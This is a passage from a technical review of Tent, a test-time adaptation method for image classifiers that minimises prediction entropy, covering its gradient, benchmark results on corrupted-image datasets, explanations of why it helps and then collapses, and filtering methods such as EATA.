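Because the predictions come before the step, the step affects predictions only from the next batch on. The first batch therefore gets exactly the predictions that test-time normalisation alone would give. The program *tent.py*, a copy of the researchers' code that also supports other normalisation layers, can run episodically, resetting the model before each batch, and can take more than one step per batch. With a reset and a single step, it discards each update before using it to predict, so episodic use needs at least two steps per batch for entropy minimisation to affect any prediction.

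Online adaptation adds one backward pass per batch to ordinary prediction. Offline adaptation takes more computation, because the network has to process all the images again to make its final predictions.

### The entropy gradient

Training changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ through their effect on the class scores, so the gradient with respect to the scores determines what Tent rewards. Let $z_k$ be the score of class $k$. Raising it increases $p_k$ and lowers every other probability, and the derivative of the softmax function gives the amounts:

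$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k}=p_c\,(\mathbb{1}[c=k]-p_k),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c=k]$ is 1 if $c=k$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $-p_c\log p_c$ with respect to $p_c$ is $-(\log p_c+1)$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-\sum_c(\log p_c+1)\,p_c\,(\mathbb{1}[c=k]-p_k)=-p_k(\log p_k+1)+p_k\sum_c p_c(\log p_c+1).$$

The last sum equals $1-H$, because $\sum_c p_c\log p_c=-H$ and the probabilities add up to 1. The ones cancel, which leaves

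$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k(\log p_k+H).$$

For an image with class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.802 and its gradients with respect to the class scores are −0.312, 0.162 and 0.150. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so the leading score rises by 0.312 times the step size and the other two fall. If the scores could move freely, one step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.789, 0.140 and 0.071 and reduce the entropy to 0.65.

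This calculation does not use the true label. With a label, the gradient of the cross-entropy would be $p_k - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for the others. If the first class is the true one, the prediction is right and this gradient is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy gradient is almost the same, so Tent's signal on this image is nearly as good as a label. If the second class is the true one, the prediction is wrong and the cross-entropy gradient is 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so entropy descent moves the scores of the first two classes in the wrong direction.

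A class's score rises if $\log p_k>-H$, that is, if $p_k>e^{-H}$. In the example the threshold is 0.448, which only the first class exceeds. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 the threshold is 0.387, so both leading classes rise equally and remain tied. Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that descent raises the highest score the most. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same gradient and notes that, because the gradient acts on every class at once, it sharpens the whole distribution instead of separating only the top candidates.

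The gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty. For the most likely of three classes, it is −0.090 when the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and −0.008 when they are 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005. It is zero when all classes are equally likely. Images of intermediate confidence therefore influence the update most, although the network is wrong about them more often than about confident ones. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) points out that many predictions are already very confident in the later stages of adaptation, and proposes a loss whose gradient does not vanish for such predictions.

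### Why Tent uses batches and few parameters

If the scores for a single image can be adjusted freely, the easiest way to reduce entropy is to give all the probability to the class that is already most probable. This leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it corrects no mistakes. Wang and colleagues avoid this trivial solution by adjusting parameters that all the images in a batch share.

A two-class example shows how sharing a parameter across images can change the class predicted for one of them. Let $z$ be the score of class A minus the score of class B, and suppose that three images have $z$ values of 2, 1 and −0.2. The network assigns the first two to A and the third to B. Suppose also that the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to all three values. For two classes, the formula above simplifies to a push of $z\,p(1-p)$ on each image, where $p$ is the probability of A. The pushes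 are 0.210, 0.197 and −0.050, and their average is 0.119. With a step size of 1, two updates raise the third image's value to about 0.05, so the network now assigns it to A. If the third image had been the only one, its value would have moved further towards B.

This change probably corrects a mistake if fog lowered the score of A in every image, but it creates one if the third image really belongs to B, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

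Real networks have thousands of shared parameters, so the effect of an update on any one image is hard to predict from that image's own gradient. Predictions can also influence each other through the loss, as in a related method that minimises the entropy of the average prediction over several views of an image. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) shows that, for any two classes, the gradient in this method favours the one with the higher average probability, even in a view that ranks them the other way round. A view that gives all its probability to one class contributes nothing to the gradient.

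Wang and colleagues give two reasons for training only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Without source data, the network's weights are the only record of what it learned, and changing them all could destroy that record. Training millions of weights through many nonlinear layers would also be slow and unstable. The affine parameters make up less than 1% of the model (about 0.2% of a ResNet-50), and each one scales or shifts a single channel.

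The paper's ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, mostly support this choice. Training all the weights never gave a lower error than leaving the network unadapted. Training only the last layer could help at first, but further updates made the results worse. Keeping the source statistics while training $\gamma$ and $\beta$ also raised the error, sometimes so much that Tent no longer beat test-time normalisation alone.

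Tent's updates seem to adapt the affine parameters to the corruption and not just to the particular images used. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found a test error of 37.3% when they adapted the network to the corrupted test images and 34.2% when they adapted it to corrupted training images instead. But the training set is larger, and with equal numbers of images the two errors differed by less than 0.1 points.

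Wang and colleagues also plotted activations under Gaussian noise. Test-time normalisation made them look more like the activations on clean images, whereas Tent made them look less like those and more like the activations of a network whose affine parameters were trained on the noisy images with their true labels. Plots of selected layers are limited evidence, but they suggest that Tent is not just a more thorough way of matching the source distribution.

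### Results on corrupted images

On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 online, in a single pass through each of the 75 test sets. Tent had an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for test-time normalisation. The best robust training method at the time, which trains the network on noise chosen to cause errors, reached 50.2%. (The paper also claims a relative improvement of 18%. Going from 49.9% to 44.0% is an improvement of 11.8%, and the larger figure matches the 51.7% and 42.3% of an earlier version.)

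The robustly trained network stayed fixed during the test. Comparing Tent with test-time normalisation is fairer, because both methods use the same images and Tent adds only entropy minimisation.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used a 26-layer residual network and the highest severity. They also tested pseudo-labels, which train the network towards its own predicted class whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. These are the average errors:

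| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Test-time training | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Test-time normalisation | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent lowers the error by 26.5 points. New normalisation statistics account for 23.5 of these points, and entropy minimisation accounts for the other 3.0. On CIFAR-100-C, entropy minimisation accounts for 5.3 of 29.9 points. Comparing Tent only with the unadapted network therefore overstates the benefit of entropy minimisation.

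The CIFAR-100-C figure may also make online adaptation look better than it is. In the earlier version of the paper, the results for the individual corruptions average 39.2% for online adaptation and 37.3% for offline. The published 37.3% therefore probably comes from a network that had already updated on the whole test set before making its final predictions.

Entropy minimisation contributes more on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. At the highest severity, the earlier version's results average 81.3% error for the unadapted network, 70.9% for test-time normalisation and 60.4% for online Tent, so the entropy step lowered the error about as much as the new statistics did. The longer test stream may be part of the reason. With the published batch sizes of 64 on ImageNet and 128 on CIFAR, one pass through the test set gives the network about 780 updates on ImageNet-C but only 79 on CIFAR-10-C.

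Under mild corruption, entropy minimisation can be useless or slightly harmful. In the paper's first version, whose experiments were offline, test-time normalisation and entropy minimisation both averaged 7.4% error on CIFAR-10-C at the lowest severity. The entropy step raised the error relative to normalisation on nine of the 15 corruptions, and on five of those the error was also higher than with no adaptation, by at most 0.7 points. On clean test images, accuracy stayed within 1% of the unadapted network's.

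A recent reproduction found much the same pattern with a larger network. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran a WideResNet-28-10 on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200 and a fresh copy of the network for each combination. These are the average accuracies at three of the severities:

| Severity | Unadapted | Test-time normalisation | Tent |
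|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% |

At severity 5, normalisation accounts for 23.1 of the 24.9 points gained with Tent. Over all 75 combinations, Tent's average advantage over normalisation was 1.1 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha warn against treating this ranking as established, because the confidence intervals for the two methods' gains overlap. That seems too cautious, since the intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions are much harder than others, which affects both methods alike. Tent also had the higher average at all five severities.

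Each adaptation method they tested did worse than the unadapted network on six or seven of the 75 combinations. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The pattern of gains and losses was nearly the same with and without entropy minimisation, which suggests that the new statistics, not the entropy step, caused most of the harm.

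### Digits, rendered objects and street scenes

Wang and colleagues also tested changes of domain. They took a 26-layer network trained to read house numbers in photographs (SVHN) and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST). Without adaptation, the network got 18.2% of the digits wrong. Test-time normalisation lowered the error to 15.7%, pseudo-labels to 12.7% and entropy minimisation to 10.0%. Here the entropy step reduced the error more than updating the normalisation statistics did.

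In the first version of the paper, they measured how much better the same affine parameters could do with more images, more passes through the data or true labels. The larger image set is the training part of MNIST, with 60,000 digits instead of 10,000, and all errors are on the test part:

| What the affine parameters train on | One pass | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, test images | 10.0% | 7.6% |
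| Entropy, training images | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| True labels | 4.8% | 0.8% |

Scaling and shifting the channels removes almost all the error when labels are available. Tent is therefore limited on this shift by its training signal, not by its small number of adjustable parameters. Entropy provides less information than labels, although using six times as many unlabelled images makes up for much of the difference.

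VisDA-C is a harder object-recognition task, in which the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs. Tent lowered a ResNet-50's error from 56.1% to 45.6%. Training every layer except the final classifier lowered it further, to 39.6%. In the ablation, by contrast, training all the weights never helped. One difference is that the final classifier stays fixed here, so the earlier layers have to produce features that the existing class boundaries can separate. SHOT, an offline method that also keeps the classifier fixed, reaches a much lower error with more training.

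The last task was semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. The source images came from the video game Grand Theft Auto (GTA), and the target images came from Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, rose from 28.8% without adaptation to 31.4% with test-time normalisation and 35.8% with Tent.

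In segmentation, Tent can also adapt to a single image, because the image has many pixels and the network makes a prediction for each one. These pixels serve as the batch, so the argument about shared parameters still applies. In one example, ten updates on a single street scene removed stray labels from the road and recovered a motorcycle and its rider, which the unadapted network had missed.

### Where Tent fails

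Tent increases the error when the digit task is reversed, from 71.3% to 79.8% for a network trained on MNIST's plain handwritten digits and tested on SVHN's house numbers. Domain adaptation with self-supervised tasks, which trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together, reaches 38.7%, so the target images do contain enough information to do much better.

Tent can lower the error even when most of the initial predictions are wrong. On ImageNet photographs with the heaviest Gaussian noise, the unadapted network has an error of 94.2%, normalisation alone reduces it to 88.1%, and online Tent reduces it to 75.5%. A high initial error is therefore not enough to explain the failure, even though it could make the entropy gradient mostly reinforce wrong answers. Whether the wrong predictions are scattered over many classes or concentrated in a few may matter more than their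 number.

More adaptation can also increase error, as it did on the heaviest contrast corruption of ImageNet-C. In the earlier version of the paper, Tent's error on this corruption was 84.3% online but 88.0% offline, after a full pass of updates. The offline error was almost as high as the 88.5% from normalisation alone. On the other 14 corruptions, offline adaptation had the lower error. Neither an average over all 15 corruptions nor the network's falling entropy would reveal this reversal.

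Tent did not improve results on ImageNet-V2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a similar new test set for CIFAR-10. Networks make more errors on these sets than on the original test sets, so the data has shifted, but not in an obvious way such as added noise or blur. Tent also relies on batch statistics, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 even when used alone, without entropy minimisation.

In their slides, Wang and colleagues plot how much Tent changed the entropy and the loss on CIFAR-100-C. Both usually fell, but in some cases the entropy fell and the loss rose. The rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the change in entropy accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of the loss changes.

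The earlier correlation of 0.61 comes from comparing different test sets on a frozen network, where entropy is a fairly good sign of how much damage the corruption has done. Once training minimises entropy directly, entropy becomes a much poorer guide to whether the predictions have improved, which matters to anyone monitoring a deployed model. Even so, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, entropy minimisation remains the basic objective of most continual methods, usually combined with other terms.

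## Why entropy minimisation first helps and then fails

Wang and colleagues motivated Tent by observing that a frozen network makes fewer mistakes on inputs where its predictions have low entropy. That doesn't explain why lowering the entropy should correct any mistakes, since a network can become more confident without changing any of its predicted classes. Older work on learning from both labelled and unlabelled data gives a better argument, about where class boundaries should lie.

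### The low-density premise

A classifier that models only the probability of each label given the input learns nothing from unlabelled inputs under ordinary maximum likelihood. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, point out that such inputs help only if one assumes that where an input lies is related to its label. They assume that the classes overlap little, so the inputs form groups separated by sparse regions, and a good class boundary runs through a sparse region.

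Entropy can express this premise because predictions are least certain near a boundary. A boundary through the middle of a dense group leaves many inputs with uncertain predictions, and moving it into a gap lowers the average entropy. This works only if the predicted probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next. A very flexible model could keep its boundary inside a dense group and still be confident about every input by changing its predictions abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so Grandvalet and Bengio add a penalty that keeps the model smooth.

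Their method maximises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{j\ \text{unlabelled}}H\big(p(x_j)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the unlabelled inputs count.

The method was tested on two normally distributed classes in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. The average error over 75 settings was 14.9% without the entropy term, 14.1% with it, and 10.4% when all the labels were available. Unlabelled examples helped mostly when the classes overlapped little, as the premise implies.

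In another test, they kept the two groups of inputs but drew the true class boundary through the middle of both, so the gap between the groups no longer separated the classes. The entropy term did no harm, because cross-validation on the labelled examples set its weight $\lambda$ close to zero. Tent has no labelled examples that could be used to check whether the gap separates the classes, so it cannot reduce the weight of the entropy term when the gap does not.

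### Entropy as an estimate of the training loss

Entropy is only one measure of confidence, so one can ask why a network should minimise it in particular. *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes an answer by Goyal and colleagues (2022), who derive the adaptation loss from the loss that trained the network.

Many training losses have the form $f(z)-y^\top z$, apart from terms that don't depend on the scores. Here $z$ is the vector of class scores, $y$ is the label written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $f$ is a convex function. For cross-entropy, $f(z)=\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$. If $\bar y$ contains the true probability of each class for an input, the expected loss is $f(z)-\bar y^\top z$, which is lowest where $\nabla f(z)=\bar y$. Good training should bring the scores close to this minimum, so $\nabla f(z)$ can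 stand in for the unknown $\bar y$. This substitute is the conjugate pseudo-label, and using it gives the adaptation loss

$$L(z)=f(z)-\nabla f(z)^\top z.$$

For cross-entropy, $\nabla f(z)$ is the softmax output and $L(z)$ is the prediction entropy. For squared loss, $f(z)=\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$, so the pseudo-label is $z$ itself and the adaptation loss is $-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$. Entropy therefore suits networks trained with cross-entropy, but those trained with another loss need a different adaptation loss. Liang and colleagues compare the method to self-training with soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. The label has to change with the scores during each update, because the gradient would be zero if it stayed fixed.

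The derivation assumes that the predicted probabilities are still correct. Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If images like it really belong to the three classes in those proportions, the expected cross-entropy is 0.80, the same as the entropy. If the true proportions are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected cross-entropy is 1.43, but the entropy is still 0.80. When a shift makes the network confidently wrong, entropy is no longer a reliable estimate of the loss, even if the adaptation loss is chosen to match the training loss. Xiao and Snoek note that methods based on pseudo-labels accumulate errors from wrong labels, as entropy minimisation does.

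### How the starting point decides the outcome

Consider a classifier with one input. The negative class is at −2, the positive class is at 2, and the boundary is at 0. The classes are equally common, and the classifier gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A shift then adds 5 to every input, so the classes are at 3 and 7. The classifier now calls everything positive and is wrong half the time, but its average entropy has fallen from 0.37 to 0.10.

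As in the earlier two-class example, suppose that entropy minimisation can only adjust a single number added to every input. The push on each input $x$ is then $x\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive class. The shifted classes are at 3 and 7, so both pushes are positive and move the inputs further from the boundary. The entropy approaches zero, but the error stays at 50%. Subtracting the new mean of 5 instead returns the classes to −2 and 2 and corrects every mistake without using the predictions.

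Because Tent normalises first, it starts in practice from a partly corrected shift. The table shows what happens in the example when normalisation removes some, all or none of the shift:

| Shift left after normalisation | Positions of the classes | Average push | Result of minimising entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and 2 | 0 | Both classes stay correct |
| 1 | −1 and 3 | −0.031 | The classes return to −2 and 2 |
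| 1.8 | −0.2 and 3.8 | 0.016 | All inputs become positive |
| 5 | 3 and 7 | 0.071 | All inputs stay positive |

With a remaining shift of 1, the low-density premise works as intended and the boundary ends up in the centre of the gap. With a remaining shift of 1.8, minimising entropy pushes the negative class across the boundary and raises the error from 0% to 50%. The change from success to failure occurs at a shift of about 1.6.

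The recovery in the second row depends on the entropy gradient being weaker for confident predictions. The uncertain class at −1 gets a stronger push than the confident class at 3, so both move left. With the adaptation loss for squared error, each push would equal the input's score, and the two classes would move right until both were positive. Later losses that keep pushing on confident predictions may therefore protect less against this failure, though this example adjusts only one number and is much simpler than a real network.

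### Adapting without the correct predictions

The simplest explanation of Tent's success is that confident predictions, which are mostly correct, guide the network on the other inputs. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing the correct predictions.

One experiment used ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3. Some were set aside for evaluation, and the rest were used to make seven reduced sets. The mildest reduction dropped every image that the network initially classified correctly. The other six dropped every image whose true class was among the network's top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 predictions. Tent ran on each set for 1,000 steps, and accuracy was measured on the images set aside.

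| Images in the adaptation set | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 12.38 points |
| Only those whose first prediction was wrong | 10.50 points |
| Only those without the true class in the top ten | 7.88 points |

The initially correct images made up 45% of the set and were more confident, with an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for all the images. The initially incorrect images must therefore have averaged about 3.65, yet adapting on them alone kept 85% of the gain. Similarly, when Press and colleagues removed images by entropy instead of correctness, they could drop many low-entropy images with little effect.

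This result weakens the confidence explanation considerably. It shows that adaptation can start without correct predictions, although they may still contribute later. Press and colleagues chose the images by their *initial* predictions. Once the shared parameters improve, the network may classify some of the remaining images correctly and learn from them in later steps.

### Tighter clusters, then drifting clusters

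Press and colleagues explain the gain through the embeddings, the feature vectors that the network passes to its final classifier. Minimising entropy pulls the embeddings of images with similar predictions together and moves the resulting clusters apart. If most images in a cluster belong to one class, this can move the ambiguous ones to the correct side of a decision boundary. The effect depends on how the images cluster and doesn't require every prediction to be right.

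To measure how well the embeddings cluster, they used the Silhouette score. For one embedding, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

so an embedding that is 2 units from its own cluster and 4 from the next one scores 0.5. Tight, well-separated clusters score close to 1.

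They also measured how far the clusters were from the embeddings the classifier was trained on. For each class, they computed the mean embedding of clean validation images. They then paired each cluster centre with one class mean to minimise the average distance within pairs, and called that average the shift distance.

Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps, using ImageNet-C and two later collections of corrupted images. Many ImageNet classes are hard to tell apart, so they limited the analysis to 16 broad classes covering about 20% of the images. With batches of 64, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, 50,000 steps would amount to 64 passes through a set of 50,000 images.

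Accuracy rose and then fell, with a turning point that depended on the data. The Silhouette score increased in more than 98% of cases, both before and after the turning point. While accuracy was rising, larger increases in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and the shift distance hardly changed or shrank. While accuracy was falling, the clusters kept tightening but also moved away from the training classes, and accuracy fell most where they moved furthest (a correlation of −0.79).

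Drift is harmful because the final classifier is frozen. Its boundaries fit the training embeddings, so a drifting cluster can cross a boundary and still be compact. The Silhouette score doesn't reveal this. The clusters come from k-means, which uses no labels, so a tight cluster can contain several classes.

The correlations don't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy, since some other change in the network could cause both. Press and colleagues mention more direct support from earlier experiments on long test streams, where the only method that didn't eventually degrade was EATA, a variant of Tent that penalises movement away from the original parameters.

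Press and colleagues also compare Tent to expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters to fit those points. In Tent, the forward pass corresponds to the assignment and the gradient step to the update. Unlike ordinary clustering, Tent's updates also move the points being clustered, which are the embeddings, so nothing keeps the solution close to the original data. In a simulation with movable points, the clusters were correct when the centres started in good positions. When the centres started in shifted positions, the clusters looked good at first but then mixed points from different classes.

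Entropy minimisation doesn't always fail after many steps. Press and colleagues report that Tent lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images. Their method for estimating accuracy from changed predictions works poorly on that dataset because adaptation changes so few predictions.

### Why predictions collapse onto one class

Drifting clusters could in principle spread their errors over many classes, but adapting networks often end up predicting just one. Kang and Guo prove a simple bound that helps to explain this. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability in a prediction, then $\log p_k\le\log p_{\max}$ for every class, and therefore

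$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\ \ge\ -\log p_{\max},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max}\ge e^{-H(p)}.$$

Now suppose that every input in a batch of $B$ ranks the same class $k^*$ first. Averaging the bound over the batch, and using the fact that $e^{-x}$ is convex, gives

$$\bar p_{k^*}\ \ge\ \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{-H(p_i)}\ \ge\ e^{-\bar H},$$

where $\bar p_{k^*}$ is the average probability of that class and $\bar H$ is the mean entropy. A mean entropy of 0.693 implies an average probability of at least 0.50, one of 0.105 implies at least 0.90, and one of 0.01 implies at least 0.99. Once the whole batch agrees on a class, lowering the entropy necessarily concentrates the predictions on it.

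The bound doesn't apply when the network ranks different classes first for different inputs, so its predictions can have very low entropy and still cover every class. The bound also holds for a batch that contains only one class, where concentrating predictions on that class is correct.

Kang and Guo argue that if a network predicts the same class for every image in a batch, it will continue to do so, because an entropy step raises each image's highest score the most. Their proof covers steps taken directly on the scores. An update to shared parameters can change which class scores highest for an image, so a network could in principle start predicting other classes. But the gradient from every image in such a batch favours the same class, and nothing in the entropy loss favours moving away from it.

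A network may come to favour one class because corruption makes its features for different images more similar. Kang and Guo found that the average cosine similarity between CLIP's features for two clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.79, and that Gaussian noise raised it to 0.92. If the features of all the images pointed in almost the same direction, CLIP would match every image to the same written description.

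Before adaptation, noise doesn't make CLIP rank the same class first for every image. The unadapted model is right on 44.7% of images across the three noise types in CIFAR-10-C, whereas always choosing one of the ten equally common classes would give 10%. Tent lowered accuracy on the noisy images to 24.0%, and by the end of the Gaussian noise stream it assigned every image to one class. On the weather corruptions, where the features were less alike, it raised accuracy from 76.5% to 84.8%.

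### Classes that merge before adaptation

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace the failure to the state of the network before its first update. A shift can move some of one class's embeddings across a fixed boundary into another class's region. The network then predicts some classes too often and others too rarely, which the researchers call prediction bias. Minimising entropy tightens the merged group of embeddings around the dominant class, so the next update starts from a stronger bias.

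Their main evidence comes from tissue images that a network classifies as normal or tumour. They trained it on images from one hospital and adapted it to those from another, where stains and scanners differ. They also tested ImageNet-C. The table gives the share of images that belong to the class named, and the share that the network assigns to it:

| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
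|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before adaptation, the network predicted "normal" for 85% of all images at hospital 5, so it must have called at least 70% of the tumour images normal. After adaptation, it found no tumours. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes photographs look like photographs of geysers, which would explain the other collapse.

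The hospital 4 result complicates their claim that entropy minimisation amplifies prediction bias. The network started with too many normal predictions, and adaptation brought their share close to the true one. As in the one-dimensional example, entropy minimisation seems to correct a small bias and enlarge a large one. The four cases don't show where the threshold between small and large lies, and it probably depends on the network and the shift.

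The network also used GroupNorm instead of BN, so Tent adjusted the affine parameters without first correcting the batch means and variances. A network with BN might have started from a smaller bias, because subtracting the batch mean can undo part of a shift that moves all embeddings in the same direction.

Nielen and colleagues tested the cause more directly by giving each predicted class equal weight in the entropy loss. With this change, the model did not collapse on any of the hospital pairs, although Tent had fallen to chance accuracy on many of them. This supports their view that the imbalance causes the collapse and isn't just an early sign of it.

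### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

Even without a collapse, the entropy objective doesn't distinguish between very different solutions that all have low entropy. In the one-dimensional example, scaling up the inputs −2 and 2 brings the entropy close to zero with every prediction correct. Moving all the inputs far to the right or far to the left also brings it close to zero, but with half the predictions wrong.

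Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, looked for this problem in a real network. They ran DeYO, a variant of Tent that leaves out images that fail its reliability criteria, five times on ImageNet-C images with the heaviest zoom blur. Each run adapted to one image at a time, and only the random seed changed between runs.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
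|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The run with the lowest entropy was more than 10 points less accurate than the best run. In every run, the normalisation parameters ended up between 0.88 and 0.95 from their starting values, but only about 0.5 from those of the other runs. The runs therefore moved mostly in the same direction, and the smaller differences between them must account for the 12-point spread in accuracy.

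Shamsi and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the objective together don't determine which solution the network should reach. Adapting to one image at a time makes the updates unusually noisy. Five runs on one corruption aren't enough to show how large the spread is under milder conditions, but they do show that final entropy is no basis for choosing between runs in this setting.

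### Competing and compatible explanations

Removing the images that the model classified correctly and confidently eliminated only 15% of the initial gain. If these images were essential, as the confidence explanation requires, removing them should have eliminated most of it, so the evidence favours the clustering explanation. Clustering also fits well with the low-density premise. Grandvalet and Bengio's method moves the boundary into a gap between groups, while Tent keeps the final classifier fixed and moves the groups away from the boundary.

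The theory of conjugate pseudo-labels is compatible with both accounts. It explains which loss suits a model trained in a given way, but even a well-matched loss can tighten the wrong clusters.

The accounts of failure from Press and colleagues and from Nielen and colleagues conflict only if one of them has to explain every failure, and neither seems to. On Gaussian noise at severity 3, Nielen and colleagues found almost no prediction bias before adaptation and no collapse afterwards. Press and colleagues, using a different network and many more steps, found that Tent eventually failed on this corruption as the embeddings drifted, so initially balanced predictions apparently don't protect a network indefinitely. On heavy fog, by contrast, predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches, so a strongly biased network can fail without a long period of drift. Kang and Guo's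 bound is compatible with both kinds of failure because it applies once the predictions in a batch agree on a class, whatever the cause.

Underspecification is compatible with all of these accounts, but it also covers differences between runs, which they leave out. Shamsi and colleagues' five runs started from the same network and adapted to the same corruption, so they had the same initial prediction bias, and their parameters moved almost equally far. Neither the initial bias nor the size of the parameter change can explain why one run reached 45.1% and another only 32.9%.

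## Filtering, class balancing and resetting to prevent collapse

Researchers have tried four main ways of making entropy minimisation safer: leaving out images likely to give misleading gradients, keeping the predictions spread over the classes, returning the parameters to their original values, and limiting how confident the network becomes. Many methods combine several of these, so an overall score rarely shows which one helped.

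### Leaving out uncertain and repetitive images

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent on only part of a set of noisy ImageNet photographs and measured accuracy on all of them. Images with low prediction entropy contributed most, and adding those with very high entropy lowered accuracy. Their method, EATA, therefore multiplies each image's entropy loss by

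$$S(x)=\begin{cases}e^{E_0-H(p)} & \text{if } H(p)<E_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad E_0=0.4\log C.$$

For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the threshold $E_0$ is 2.76. An image with an entropy of 3 has no influence, one with an entropy of 2.5 has a weight of 1.3, and one with an entropy of 1 has a weight of 5.8.

EATA's second filter leaves out images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. It keeps a running average of the predicted probabilities and uses an image only if the cosine similarity between its prediction and this average is below 0.05. Niu and colleagues wanted to save computation, since similar predictions produce similar gradients, but the filter also discourages predictions from concentrating on a few classes. If the average is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives one class probability 1 has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1000}=0.032$ and passes.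 Once that class's share of the average rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, the similarity exceeds 0.05, and the filter excludes even images predicted to be in that class with probability 1.

The last part of EATA is a penalty on changing important parameters:

$$\beta\sum_i\omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is an affine parameter, $\theta_i^0$ is its original value and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The importance $\omega_i$ is the average squared gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that parameter, measured on unlabelled source-like images with the network's own predictions as labels. If a small change in a parameter would strongly affect predictions on ordinary photographs, moving it adds a large penalty.

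The table shows what the two filters do on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise:

| Images that contribute | Error, severity 3 | Number used | Error, severity 5 | Number used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as in Tent | 45.3% | 50,000 | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| Low entropy, weighted | 43.0% | 37,943 | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| Low entropy, weighted, not repetitive | 42.6% | 29,051 | 65.0% | 19,121 |

The entropy weights and threshold provide most of the accuracy, and the redundancy filter mainly reduces the number of gradients. EATA is only slightly faster than Tent, taking 102 seconds rather than 113 for 50,000 images, partly because the selected images go through the network twice, once with the whole batch for selection and once more for the gradients. The penalty also requires images from the source distribution (2,000 in these experiments, though a few hundred were enough), which fully test-time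 adaptation is meant to work without.

### Testing whether a prediction depends on shape

An entropy threshold doesn't help when the network is confident for the wrong reason. Waterbirds is a dataset of waterbird and landbird images in which the usual link between bird and background can break at test time. In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) looked at the combination of bird and background on which their network did worst. The quarter of those images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy.

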